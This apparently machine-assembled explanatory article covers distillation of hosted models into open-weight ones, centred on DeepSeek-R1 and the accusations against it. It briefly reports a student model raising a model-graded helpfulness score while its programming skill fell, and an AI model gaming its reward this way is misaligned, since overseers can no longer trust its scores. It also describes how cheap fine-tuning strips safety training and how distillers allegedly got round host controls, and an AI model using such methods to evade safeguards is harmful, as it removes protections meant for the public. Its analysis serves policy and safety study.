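# Distillation from Western hosted AI models into open-weight models

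## Hosted models, open weights and the question of inheritance

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. It became controversial in January 2025, when OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models without permission. Other American developers have since made similar accusations. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

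The safety side of this dispute needs more explanation than the commercial side, starting with how the two groups of companies distribute their models.

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what text the model produces in response to its input. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs on servers belonging to its developer or a cloud provider. Users send requests and receive text, but they can't download the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. People often call these models "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate because, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, most of their developers keep their training data and training code private.

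### What a host can do

Every request to a hosted model passes through machines that the host controls, which gives the host most of its power. The host can check who its customers are, keep logs, filter requests and answers, and close the accounts of people who break its rules. It can also withdraw a version of the model after releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that it released later that year and that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A website such as Hugging Face, where most people go to download models,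 can take a file down, which puts off casual users but doesn't remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

Filters may also be lost when a model is downloaded, because a filter is a separate program and whoever runs the model decides whether to switch it on. DeepSeek's hosted service checks each conversation against a list of keywords, then passes suspicious ones to a second model, which reviews them against written safety standards and can have the answer withdrawn. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the company's best-known model, reports the results of putting 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English to that model with and without this system. The model alone gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions, compared with 8.5% for the filtered service. The filter also increased the share of questions that were rejected outright from 5.6% to 27.3%.

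The developer produced these figures on its own test, with another AI model as the judge, so the exact percentages warrant some caution. But people download the bare model, without the filter. DeepSeek recommends that anyone who offers R1 as a service build a similar filter, but it cannot enforce this.

### Why a refusal comes out again

A refusal occurs when a model or a filter classes a request as dangerous and does not answer it. Filters sit outside the weights, but developers also train refusals into the weights. One common method is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. The examples pair dangerous requests with polite refusals, and the training adjusts the weights until the model also refuses dangerous requests that it has not seen before.

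Someone who holds the weights can use the same kind of training to remove a model's safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several demonstrations, including one by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing. Researchers have tried to build models that resist this, but *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that fewer than 100 training examples can reverse those techniques too. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models already fine-tuned to disable the safeguards, so a would-be misuser may not even have to do the training.

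The usual explanation is that safety training changes what a model tends to do far more than what it can do. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain. On this view, a model that declines to explain something dangerous still has the knowledge, and a little more training brings it out.

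One fair objection to separating hosted from open-weight models here is that some hosts let customers fine-tune a model through the host's own service, without seeing the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment that broke a hosted model's safety training this way, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. It concludes that restricting open weights leaves the deeper weakness in place. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* counters that removing refusals is far cheaper when the weights are public, which is hard to reconcile with a cost of under $0.20 on a hosted model. Its stronger point is that the damage is irreversible with public weights. A host can inspect the training data that a customer uploads, close the account and delete the altered model, none of which is possible once someone has downloaded the weights to their own machine.

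### Teachers, students and terms of use

In distillation, the model that supplies the outputs is the teacher and the model that trains on them is the student. Developers ordinarily use it to make cheaper versions of their own products. DeepSeek released R1 alongside six smaller models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its engineers made them by fine-tuning open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples. The students cost much less to run than their teacher and keep a good part of its skill at mathematics and code. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of abusing the technique, describes this use as routine and legitimate, and the US agencies took the same view of the technique in their advisory.

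The accusers object to distillation from another company's model against that company's terms of use. The neutral name for this is unauthorised distillation; accusers prefer to call it "illicit" or "adversarial" distillation, and sometimes an "attack". *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, notes that distillation is not illegal, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. By contrast, DeepSeek's release note for R1 told users that they could use the model's outputs for fine-tuning and distillation as they liked (DeepSeek, 2025).

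A reasoning model writes out its working step by step before it gives a final answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, is more useful for training a student model than the answer alone, because it contains a method for reaching the answer. OpenAI hid the traces of o1, its first reasoning model. DeepSeek let users read R1's, and *Reasoning Revealed*, an article on the preview version, identified this as the difference between the two models.

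Hiding the trace is an output control, a measure that limits what others can learn from a hosted model's outputs. Other output controls include classifiers that flag traffic patterns suggesting someone is harvesting answers, and changes to responses that make them less useful as training data. Customer restrictions limit who may use the model at all, based on country, ownership or verified identity. Anthropic, for instance, does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

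Unlike either of these, a refusal concerns one request and the harm that answering it might do. Distillation works through requests that are individually harmless, so a host could refuse every dangerous question and still have its model distilled. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful, well-reasoned data analysis. There is no reason for a safety filter to block this prompt, which becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

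### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, released R1 on 20 January 2025. It was a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, too large for an ordinary computer, though people without such hardware could rent it. DeepSeek put the weights on the internet under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell what they download, and claimed performance "on par with OpenAI-o1". The comparison in DeepSeek's paper mostly bears this out for mathematics and code and less so elsewhere:

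| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics, % correct | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces | competitive programming, rating | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | real software repairs, % solved | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science, % correct | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | recall of facts, % correct | 30.1 | 47.0 |

The o1 column comes from OpenAI's published results, because DeepSeek's engineers had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. Some outside support came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers. R1 shared first place there four days after its release, tied with o1 and a Google model in the ranking adjusted for writing style. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to o1 and $60 per million returned, about 27 times R1's prices of $0.55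 and $2.19.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts that American policy circles reacted with alarm and confusion, and that many people called it a Sputnik moment. Most of that alarm was about competition, and how a company that reportedly spent roughly $6 million on training could have come so close to laboratories that had invested far more.

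R1 mattered for safety because anyone could now download a model this close to the best hosted ones. Open-weight models already existed, but a wide gap between them and the hosted frontier would have given hosts time to safeguard newly dangerous capabilities. Since R1, *International AI Safety Report 2026* has put the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) at only several months, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* at about six months, roughly constant for several years. DeepSeek's engineers acknowledged that a user who got round R1's safeguards could obtain dangerous plans, that better reasoning made such plans more workable, and that further fine-tuning of a public model could undo its protections.

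### The substitution argument, and a complication

All this suggests a simple argument about hosted models, called the substitution argument here. Anyone refused by a hosted model can download an open-weight model of nearly the same ability, remove its refusals and run it unmonitored. Safeguards on hosted models therefore do little to stop the misusers they are meant to stop.

The serious misuse in question involves biological or chemical weapons, or cyberattacks. A model has a hazardous capability if it can give substantial help with such harm. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post, comes close to making the substitution argument when it describes the trained-in guardrails that Anthropic relies on for Claude as little or no defence in the case of open models.

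In the debate over whether to release weights, the standard test is marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. The substitution argument applies the same test to a hosted model's safeguards, by considering how much danger they remove given what anyone can already download. Both uses of the test assume that the stock of downloadable models is fixed.

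If open-weight models learn from hosted outputs, closed developers are partly a source of the alternative that is said to make their safeguards pointless. A company would be refusing a dangerous request while its answers to millions of ordinary ones helped to build a model that will comply with it. Anthropic makes a version of this claim, arguing that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards and that the risk multiplies if their developers then release the weights. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in preventing distillation. Just Security, which favours sanctions on the Chinese companies, is more careful. It says that safeguards "do not necessarily transfer" and that it is difficult to measure from outside how much capability a distillation campaign yields.

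If distillation accounts for much of the capability of open-weight models, including hazardous capability, then output controls and customer restrictions serve safety as well as revenue, because they could widen the gap, and the substitution argument depends on that gap being narrow. If Chinese developers would have reached the same point anyway, the controls do little beyond protecting revenue, and the substitution argument is not weakened. The parties disagree about how much distillation contributed. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several.

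DeepSeek's engineers write that R1's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They add that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. If so, a model can inherit some knowledge from OpenAI's models without its developer opening an OpenAI account, through answers that OpenAI's users had already posted on the web.

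## How one model is trained on another's outputs

Deliberate distillation follows a fairly fixed sequence of steps, and researchers have published the details for teacher models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. A base model can also pick up OpenAI's answers by accident from ordinary web pages.

### From prompts to a trained student

The developer first needs prompts. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, more than half of them from one collection of mathematics problems. A developer who is short of questions can have the teacher model write them. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) started with ten trivia questions and had ChatGPT produce 6,000 more, with answers.

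The next step is to collect the teacher's answers. The s1 team sent every question to Gemini Flash Thinking, a hosted Google model, and saved the reasoning trace and the solution. Gudibande and colleagues also built a larger, general-purpose collection without querying OpenAI's models, using ChatGPT conversations that users had already posted online.

Most developers then discard much of the data they collected. DeepSeek's engineers sampled several answers to each reasoning question, kept the correct ones, and dropped traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. The s1 team removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, then every question that either of two existing Qwen models (Alibaba's open-weight family) could already solve. From the remaining 24,496, they chose 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long traces. A second hosted model, Claude 3.5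 Sonnet, graded the Qwen models' answers and sorted the questions by subject.

In fine-tuning, the simplest step, the student receives a question and learns to reproduce the teacher's text one token at a time. DeepSeek trained its students on 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens per pass, and made two or three passes. Fine-tuning on the s1 set took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

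Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems itself and training makes its better-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek skipped this stage for its small models, although *DeepSeek-R1* says adding it could have improved them substantially.

### What an outsider does not see

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The user sees only the tokens picked.

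The original form of distillation trained a small network to match the probabilities that a larger one assigned to each possible answer. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a picture of a BMW. A good image classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and these ratios carry information about how the classifier generalises. On handwritten digits, a small network trained in the normal way made 146 test errors. When also trained to match a larger network's probabilities, it made 74, close to the larger network's 67. The researchers then repeated the experiment with every 3 removed from the small network's training data. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

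Training works by reducing a number called the loss. In classical distillation the main part of the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. For one position in a text it is

$$L_{\text{full}} = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary, $p(v)$ is the teacher's probability for that token given the text so far, and $q(v)$ is the student's. The loss is zero only when the two agree on every token. In the full recipe, which *KDExplainer* (2021) writes out, there is a second term for the known correct answer, and both sets of probabilities are flattened by a "temperature" so that small ones count for more.

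Customers of a hosted model usually can't compute this, because they don't have $p(v)$. Kim and Rush's *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), written for machine translation, describes a method that needs only text: have the teacher generate outputs, then train the student on them as if they were ordinary training data. The loss at each position becomes

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log q(y)$$

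where $y$ is the token that the teacher actually wrote. This is the cross-entropy loss of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for translation, calls the two versions "soft" and "hard" distillation.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the teacher is solving an equation and has written "The easiest first step is to", and only four tokens can come next. With either loss, a training step moves the student's score for each token in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own probability. The targets are the teacher's full probabilities if the developer has them, but if the developer has only the text, and the teacher happened to write "factor", the target is 1 for "factor" and 0 for the other three.

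| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push, full probabilities | Push, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| factor | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.30 | +0.70 |
| expand | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| substitute | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| guess | 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.49 | −0.50 |

The full loss is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.09 ln(0.09/0.1) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5), or about 0.70. The text-only loss is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. Both losses steer the student away from guessing, but the text-only loss also makes the student less likely to write "expand", which the teacher would have chosen three times in ten.

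Repeating the request helps because, over many samples, "expand" appears 30% of the time and the average push approaches the full-probability column. In principle, the outside developer mostly loses efficiency, though the loss can be large in practice. After 100 samples, there is still a 37% chance that "guess" has never appeared. Long answers also diverge after a few words, so the developer rarely gets two samples at the same position. If the host always returns the most probable text, repeating the request adds nothing.

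Text has the advantage of working between any two models. Comparing probabilities directly requires both models to split text into the same tokens, and models from different companies generally don't. Some methods, including *ACTD* (2026), avoid this requirement, but DeepSeek trained its Qwen and Llama students on text alone, even though it had full access to R1. Its results are therefore a fair guide to what an outsider could do, provided the outsider can see complete reasoning traces, which some hosts hide.

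### Other jobs for a teacher

Anthropic's February 2026 accusation against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, describes three ways to use a teacher model beyond copying its ordinary answers. DeepSeek's paper documents close equivalents of all three using DeepSeek's own models. The paper doesn't settle whether the accusation is true, but it shows how the techniques work.

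One method is to have the teacher model write out reasoning. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a completed response and asked it to write out the reasoning behind it step by step. This reconstructed reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer, but a student model can still learn from it. For R1, DeepSeek paid people to rewrite some raw reasoning traces in a more natural style, had a language model rewrite more in the same way, and had people check the output.

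A model can also be trained on another model's grades. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A simple program can check a mathematics answer but not an essay or a piece of advice, so developers use a model, called a reward model, to judge those. In DeepSeek's version of reinforcement learning, the student writes 16 answers to a question, and each answer $i$ gets an "advantage" based on its score $r_i$.

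$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

which is positive if it beat the average of the group. Training then makes the answers with positive advantages more likely. To build its judge of helpfulness, DeepSeek had its V3 model compare pairs of answers four times each, in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs where the preference was clear. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude in a similar role, grading answers against a rubric.

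A student trained this way may never receive a sentence the teacher wrote, so any resemblance between the two would be hard to spot from their prose. A student graded by a model can also learn to raise its score without getting better. DeepSeek's engineers saw the helpfulness score rise while performance on programming problems fell. They used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of training.

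The third use is to generate tasks. DeepSeek had 7,655 problems from two programming contest sites but not the hidden tests that decide whether a solution is right. It used one of its earlier models to write programs that generate tests, then kept the tests that separated known correct submissions from known incorrect ones. Anthropic says that distillers use Claude to produce tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. Because the student model learns from its own attempts at such tasks, it is difficult to say how much of the resulting ability came from the teacher.

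### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

The answer to a problem in AIME, the American competition used in many of these tests, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it gives a student at most about ten bits of information. The mathematics examples in DeepSeek's collection average 6,094 tokens, and the student learns to predict every token. They show how to set up the problem, try an approach, notice a mistake and go back. DeepSeek's engineers point out that solutions written by people often leave out the checking and reconsidering.

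A model without these habits gains little from extra attempts. GPT-4o, which answers without a long trace, solved 9.3% of the 2024 AIME problems. When DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each problem and took the most common one, GPT-4o's score rose to 13.4%, far below R1's score with a single attempt.

The traces seem to be useful even when they reach a wrong answer. Muennighoff and colleagues' automated grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions in the s1 set as correct. They deliberately kept the incorrect ones because they wanted the student model to learn the reasoning process, and the model still improved a great deal.

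A reasoning model can also be the better teacher for tasks that have little to do with mathematics. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained students with under a billion parameters to write summaries, using two teachers of equal size. The reasoning teacher's student scored 75.1 on a quality checklist, while the other teacher's student scored 56.9, no better than the same model without distillation. But the reasoning teacher's own summaries also scored about 20 points higher than the other teacher's, so its student may have done better only because it learned from better examples.

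### How much a student gains

DeepSeek's six small models are the most informative public demonstration of training one model on another's outputs. The first three score columns give the percentage of correct answers, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
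| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

The 7-billion-parameter student is far ahead of GPT-4o in competition mathematics and about level with it on graduate-level science, where knowledge counts for more.

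These scores reflect both distillation and the strength of the models that DeepSeek started with. A second experiment separates the two better. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems, instead of distilling R1 into it. This version reached 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled version. The distilled version also scored 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench and 7 points higher on GPQA Diamond. Since both versions began from the same weights, any test questions that had leaked into Qwen's original training data should have helped both.

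The result shows that a mid-sized model does better by training on a strong reasoning model's outputs than by reinforcement learning alone, but not that a company building a very large model needs another model to copy. Reinforcement learning alone took DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter base model from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, higher than any of the distilled students. Distillation also requires someone to train the teacher first. DeepSeek puts the cost of R1's reinforcement learning and training data at $294,000 in rented computing, excluding the base model, and the students benefited from that work for the cost of some fine-tuning.

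The s1 experiment shows how little training a student model can need. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on its 1,000 Gemini examples, which raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score rose to 56.7% when the experiment also made the model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. Gemini scored 60.0%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so fine-tuning raised the number of correct answers from 8 to 15, and small differences between models mean very little.

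Choosing the examples well mattered more than having many of them. Training on a random 1,000 from the same pool gave a score of 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, one problem better than the chosen 1,000, but took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7. DeepSeek's student of the same size did much better than either, but it had a different teacher and 800 times as many examples as s1. The s1 team says it is an open question whether 1,000 examples could ever be enough to match it.

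Their explanation is that the student could already reason. Its pretraining (the first and longest stage, on trillions of tokens of text) had included plenty of worked reasoning, and they hypothesize that the 1,000 examples only activated that ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states more firmly that the result reveals an ability latent in the pretrained weights. If so, a distilled model's score reflects the quality of its own pretraining as much as what it learned from the teacher.

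### The 2023 case against imitation

The best-known study of training one model to imitate another, by Gudibande and colleagues, concluded that imitation doesn't work. In early 2023, several groups had fine-tuned LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on ChatGPT conversations and announced that they had nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues tested the claim by training their own imitators, with up to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT text.

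At first the imitators looked excellent. Crowd workers rated about 70% of their answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Tests with definite answers gave a very different picture. Natural Questions asks for facts of the kind found in Wikipedia:

| Model | No imitation | After general ChatGPT conversations | After questions and answers like the test's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
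| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. General imitation had made the students worse at recalling facts, and it didn't improve their coding or general problem-solving either.

The student models had mainly copied ChatGPT's style. Before training, LLaMA used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT used one. After training, it did so in 81%, almost as often as ChatGPT itself uses a list again when given the same prompt a second time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The student models also became somewhat more likely to refuse certain requests, as ChatGPT does. Crowd workers who don't know the subject have trouble telling a confident wrong answer from a confident right one.

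Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pretraining, and that modest fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use the ability it already has. They advised open developers to build better base models instead of looking for a shortcut. They acknowledged that imitation works for narrow tasks, as the last column shows, and that using the teacher as a judge might work better than copying its text.

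This is nearly the same theory that the s1 team gave for its success. The two papers disagree much less than their headlines suggest, and the main change between them was in the inputs. Qwen2.5 was a far stronger base model than LLaMA, so it had more ability for training to bring out. The training text consisted of long worked solutions, whereas the 2023 data was mostly chat. DeepSeek also checked the answers and used nearly 30 times as much text as the largest 2023 experiment.

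The later work also used different tests. AIME and LiveCodeBench mainly measure problem-solving method, which a reasoning trace shows in full. Natural Questions measures factual knowledge, and a trace can contain only a few facts. DeepSeek published no scores for its distilled models on a test of plain factual recall. The later work therefore overturns the 2023 conclusion for reasoning but leaves it largely intact for broad knowledge.

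### Teachers from another family

When a Chinese developer distils an American model, the teacher and student come from different model families, with different training data and writing styles. The models distilled from R1 show that this can work well. Studies from 2026 suggest that distillation across families is less reliable than distillation within one, and that a stronger teacher helps less than one might expect.

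The most favourable results come from *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), which used two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 to teach Qwen2.5 student models. Distillation helped on all five tasks chosen for the test, and the larger teacher worked at least as well as the smaller one on four of them.

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired a wider range of teachers and students and found no simple rule for which teachers work best. Teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often did worse than one with 32 billion. R1's traces often did little to improve a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, apparently because they were too advanced for it. Traces from gpt-oss often gave worse results, which the paper attributes to unfamiliar reasoning patterns. Because gpt-oss is an OpenAI model and many of the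 students were Qwen models, these tests are about as close as public experiments come to the transfer that OpenAI complains of.

A student model can also pick up its teacher's weaknesses. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) trained a Qwen student on a science model's explanations, and the student's score on the target task rose from 19.3 to 31.3. When the teacher had been tuned so heavily on one task that it got worse at others, the student became excellent at that task but also got worse at the others.

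More advanced methods have the same problem. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token, so training corrects the student's own mistakes. *CompassOPD* (2026) found that this kept improving a small Qwen3 model when the teacher was also a Qwen3, but levelled off early when the teacher came from the next generation, Qwen3.5. Using a teacher that scored 16.7 points higher made only a marginal difference. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation from a teacher in another model family improved the student, but less than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning that used the teacher's preferences selectively worked best. Both on-policy distillation and this selective method require the teacher's probabilities, so neither is possible when the host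 returns only text.

Most of the students in these experiments have 14 billion parameters or fewer. The models involved in the accusations are many times larger, and their developers have the resources to try several teachers, keep the traces that suit the student, and add reinforcement learning afterwards. A company that did this could get more out of a foreign teacher than these studies did, but it would also have less need for that teacher because it would start with a stronger base model.

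## The evidence that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's and other American models

American AI companies describe strong evidence that DeepSeek's staff collected outputs from their models in bulk, at least by 2026. Outsiders can't check most of it because the companies have kept their logs private. The evidence that R1, released in January 2025, got its reasoning ability from OpenAI's models is much weaker. Some of that evidence would look the same if DeepSeek had simply trained on web text that included many ChatGPT answers.

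### The first accusations

Within days of R1's release, OpenAI said that Chinese companies and others were constantly trying to distil American models. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and OpenAI was looking into several entities, including DeepSeek, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*. OpenAI also told the Financial Times that it had linked DeepSeek to distillation. Microsoft had reportedly noticed suspicious data transfers through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024, according to iAfrica. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (Taipei Times, 2026).

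OpenAI and Microsoft did not publish the number of requests, the prompts, or their grounds for connecting the accounts to DeepSeek. These details matter because traffic from late 2024 is early enough to have helped the original R1. Later summaries have also made the claim stronger. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, states that both companies claimed R1 had trained partly on ChatGPT. The reports on Microsoft say only that it had seen suspicious traffic and joined an investigation.

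In April 2025, the House of Representatives' select committee on China concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had created R1 by unlawfully distilling OpenAI's models. Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, repeated this finding a year later in his testimony to the same committee, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. He told its members that independent reporting had corroborated the claim, but the two news articles he cites cover OpenAI's own investigation and Sacks's remark, so both rely on the accusers.

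Citing DeepSeek's own paper, Mahmood also writes that DeepSeek described using external data to improve R1, and that its researchers probably began by collecting a few thousand samples through a few accounts. The paper describes a few thousand examples used to start R1's training, and he may mean these. If so, the paper contradicts him, because DeepSeek's engineers say they generated those examples with R1-Zero, an earlier model of their own that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone.

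Lutz Finger, a visiting lecturer at Cornell University, told the South China Morning Post that OpenAI's complaint was ironic because OpenAI had also broken publishers' terms by training ChatGPT on news articles. His criticism has no bearing on whether DeepSeek did what OpenAI alleged.

### What o1 kept from its users

The simplest version of the charge is that DeepSeek copied the reasoning of o1, which OpenAI had released in preview four months before R1. DeepSeek could not have done this through ordinary use of o1, because o1 hid its reasoning steps, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* noted when R1 appeared. Customers received the final answer and at most a summary of the reasoning.

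DeepSeek could have got round o1's hidden reasoning in several ways. Its staff might have found a method of making o1 reveal the hidden text. They might have asked a model to write out plausible reasoning for a finished answer, as Anthropic later accused DeepSeek of doing with Claude. Or they might have used OpenAI's models for other work, such as grading answers or writing ordinary prose. Only the first method would have let DeepSeek train R1 on o1's actual reasoning, and it would have required deliberate circumvention. That is a more serious accusation than bulk copying and needs its own evidence.

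Outside researchers also can't compare R1's reasoning with o1's, because OpenAI never released o1's raw reasoning traces. They can compare the models' final answers. OpenAI has both models' traces and could compare them itself. A close match would be damaging to DeepSeek, because o1's raw traces weren't on the web, where a crawler could have collected them by accident.

### OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's counts

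OpenAI made a more detailed case in a memo to the House committee on 12 February 2026. It said an internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had tried to get past its restrictions by using third-party routers, which forward requests and so conceal their source. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically. In a passage quoted by the Taipei Times, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work.

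Other parts of the memo concern Chinese developers in general. Computer Weekly quotes OpenAI as saying these developers had moved beyond extracting reasoning traces to pipelines that combine synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences. OpenAI added that Chinese companies relied on networks of unauthorised resellers. FDD attributes the use of resellers to DeepSeek in particular, but OpenAI doesn't single out DeepSeek in the words Computer Weekly quotes.

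The memo is stronger evidence than the 2025 statements because it connects accounts to employees. Still, the Taipei Times report doesn't give the number of accounts or requests, or the dates of the activity. Code that queries OpenAI's models automatically could have an innocent purpose. DeepSeek's engineers report R1's score on ArenaHard, a test in which GPT-4 judges the answers, so they had a reason to send GPT-4 many requests other than to train on its replies. Masking the source of the requests looks worse, but anyone in China who wanted to use OpenAI's models for any purpose had a motive to do it. DeepSeek's engineers had complained of trouble reaching o1 from mainland China.

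Anthropic published its first figures eleven days after OpenAI's memo. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, to DeepSeek. The accounts involved sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods, and Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace them to specific DeepSeek researchers. Anthropic also based its accusations as a whole on matching internet addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour.

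Anthropic says that, besides the reasoning and grading tasks described earlier, the accounts asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. If that description is accurate, these requests are good evidence that the purpose was training, because the alternatives would be useful to a developer preparing a chatbot for the Chinese market but of little use to someone comparing Claude with a competing model.

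Just Security interprets OpenAI's memo as corroborating the same pattern. Similar observations by OpenAI and Anthropic on their separate systems make a stronger case than one company's would, but they are not fully independent. Both companies compete with DeepSeek, and Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July 2026. That is about 860,000 a day, so five hours of this traffic would exceed the entire February figure.

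The method had also changed. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek identified customers who were using DeepSeek's models through certain coding tools, secretly passed some of their requests to Claude Opus, and returned Claude's answers as its own. Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of recovering Claude's full reasoning when Anthropic's system would normally have returned only a summary.

As evidence of who was behind the traffic, Anthropic describes what some of the customers had typed. An employee of a Chinese technology company submitted internal documents about a flagship AI programme. An IT operator working with data from a Russian defence agency exposed live credentials for a government database. Engineers in China were building a tool to compare people's movements with police records. Someone running a benchmark would be unlikely to send Anthropic material like this. If these users believed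 they were talking to DeepSeek, DeepSeek or an intermediary was forwarding their requests.

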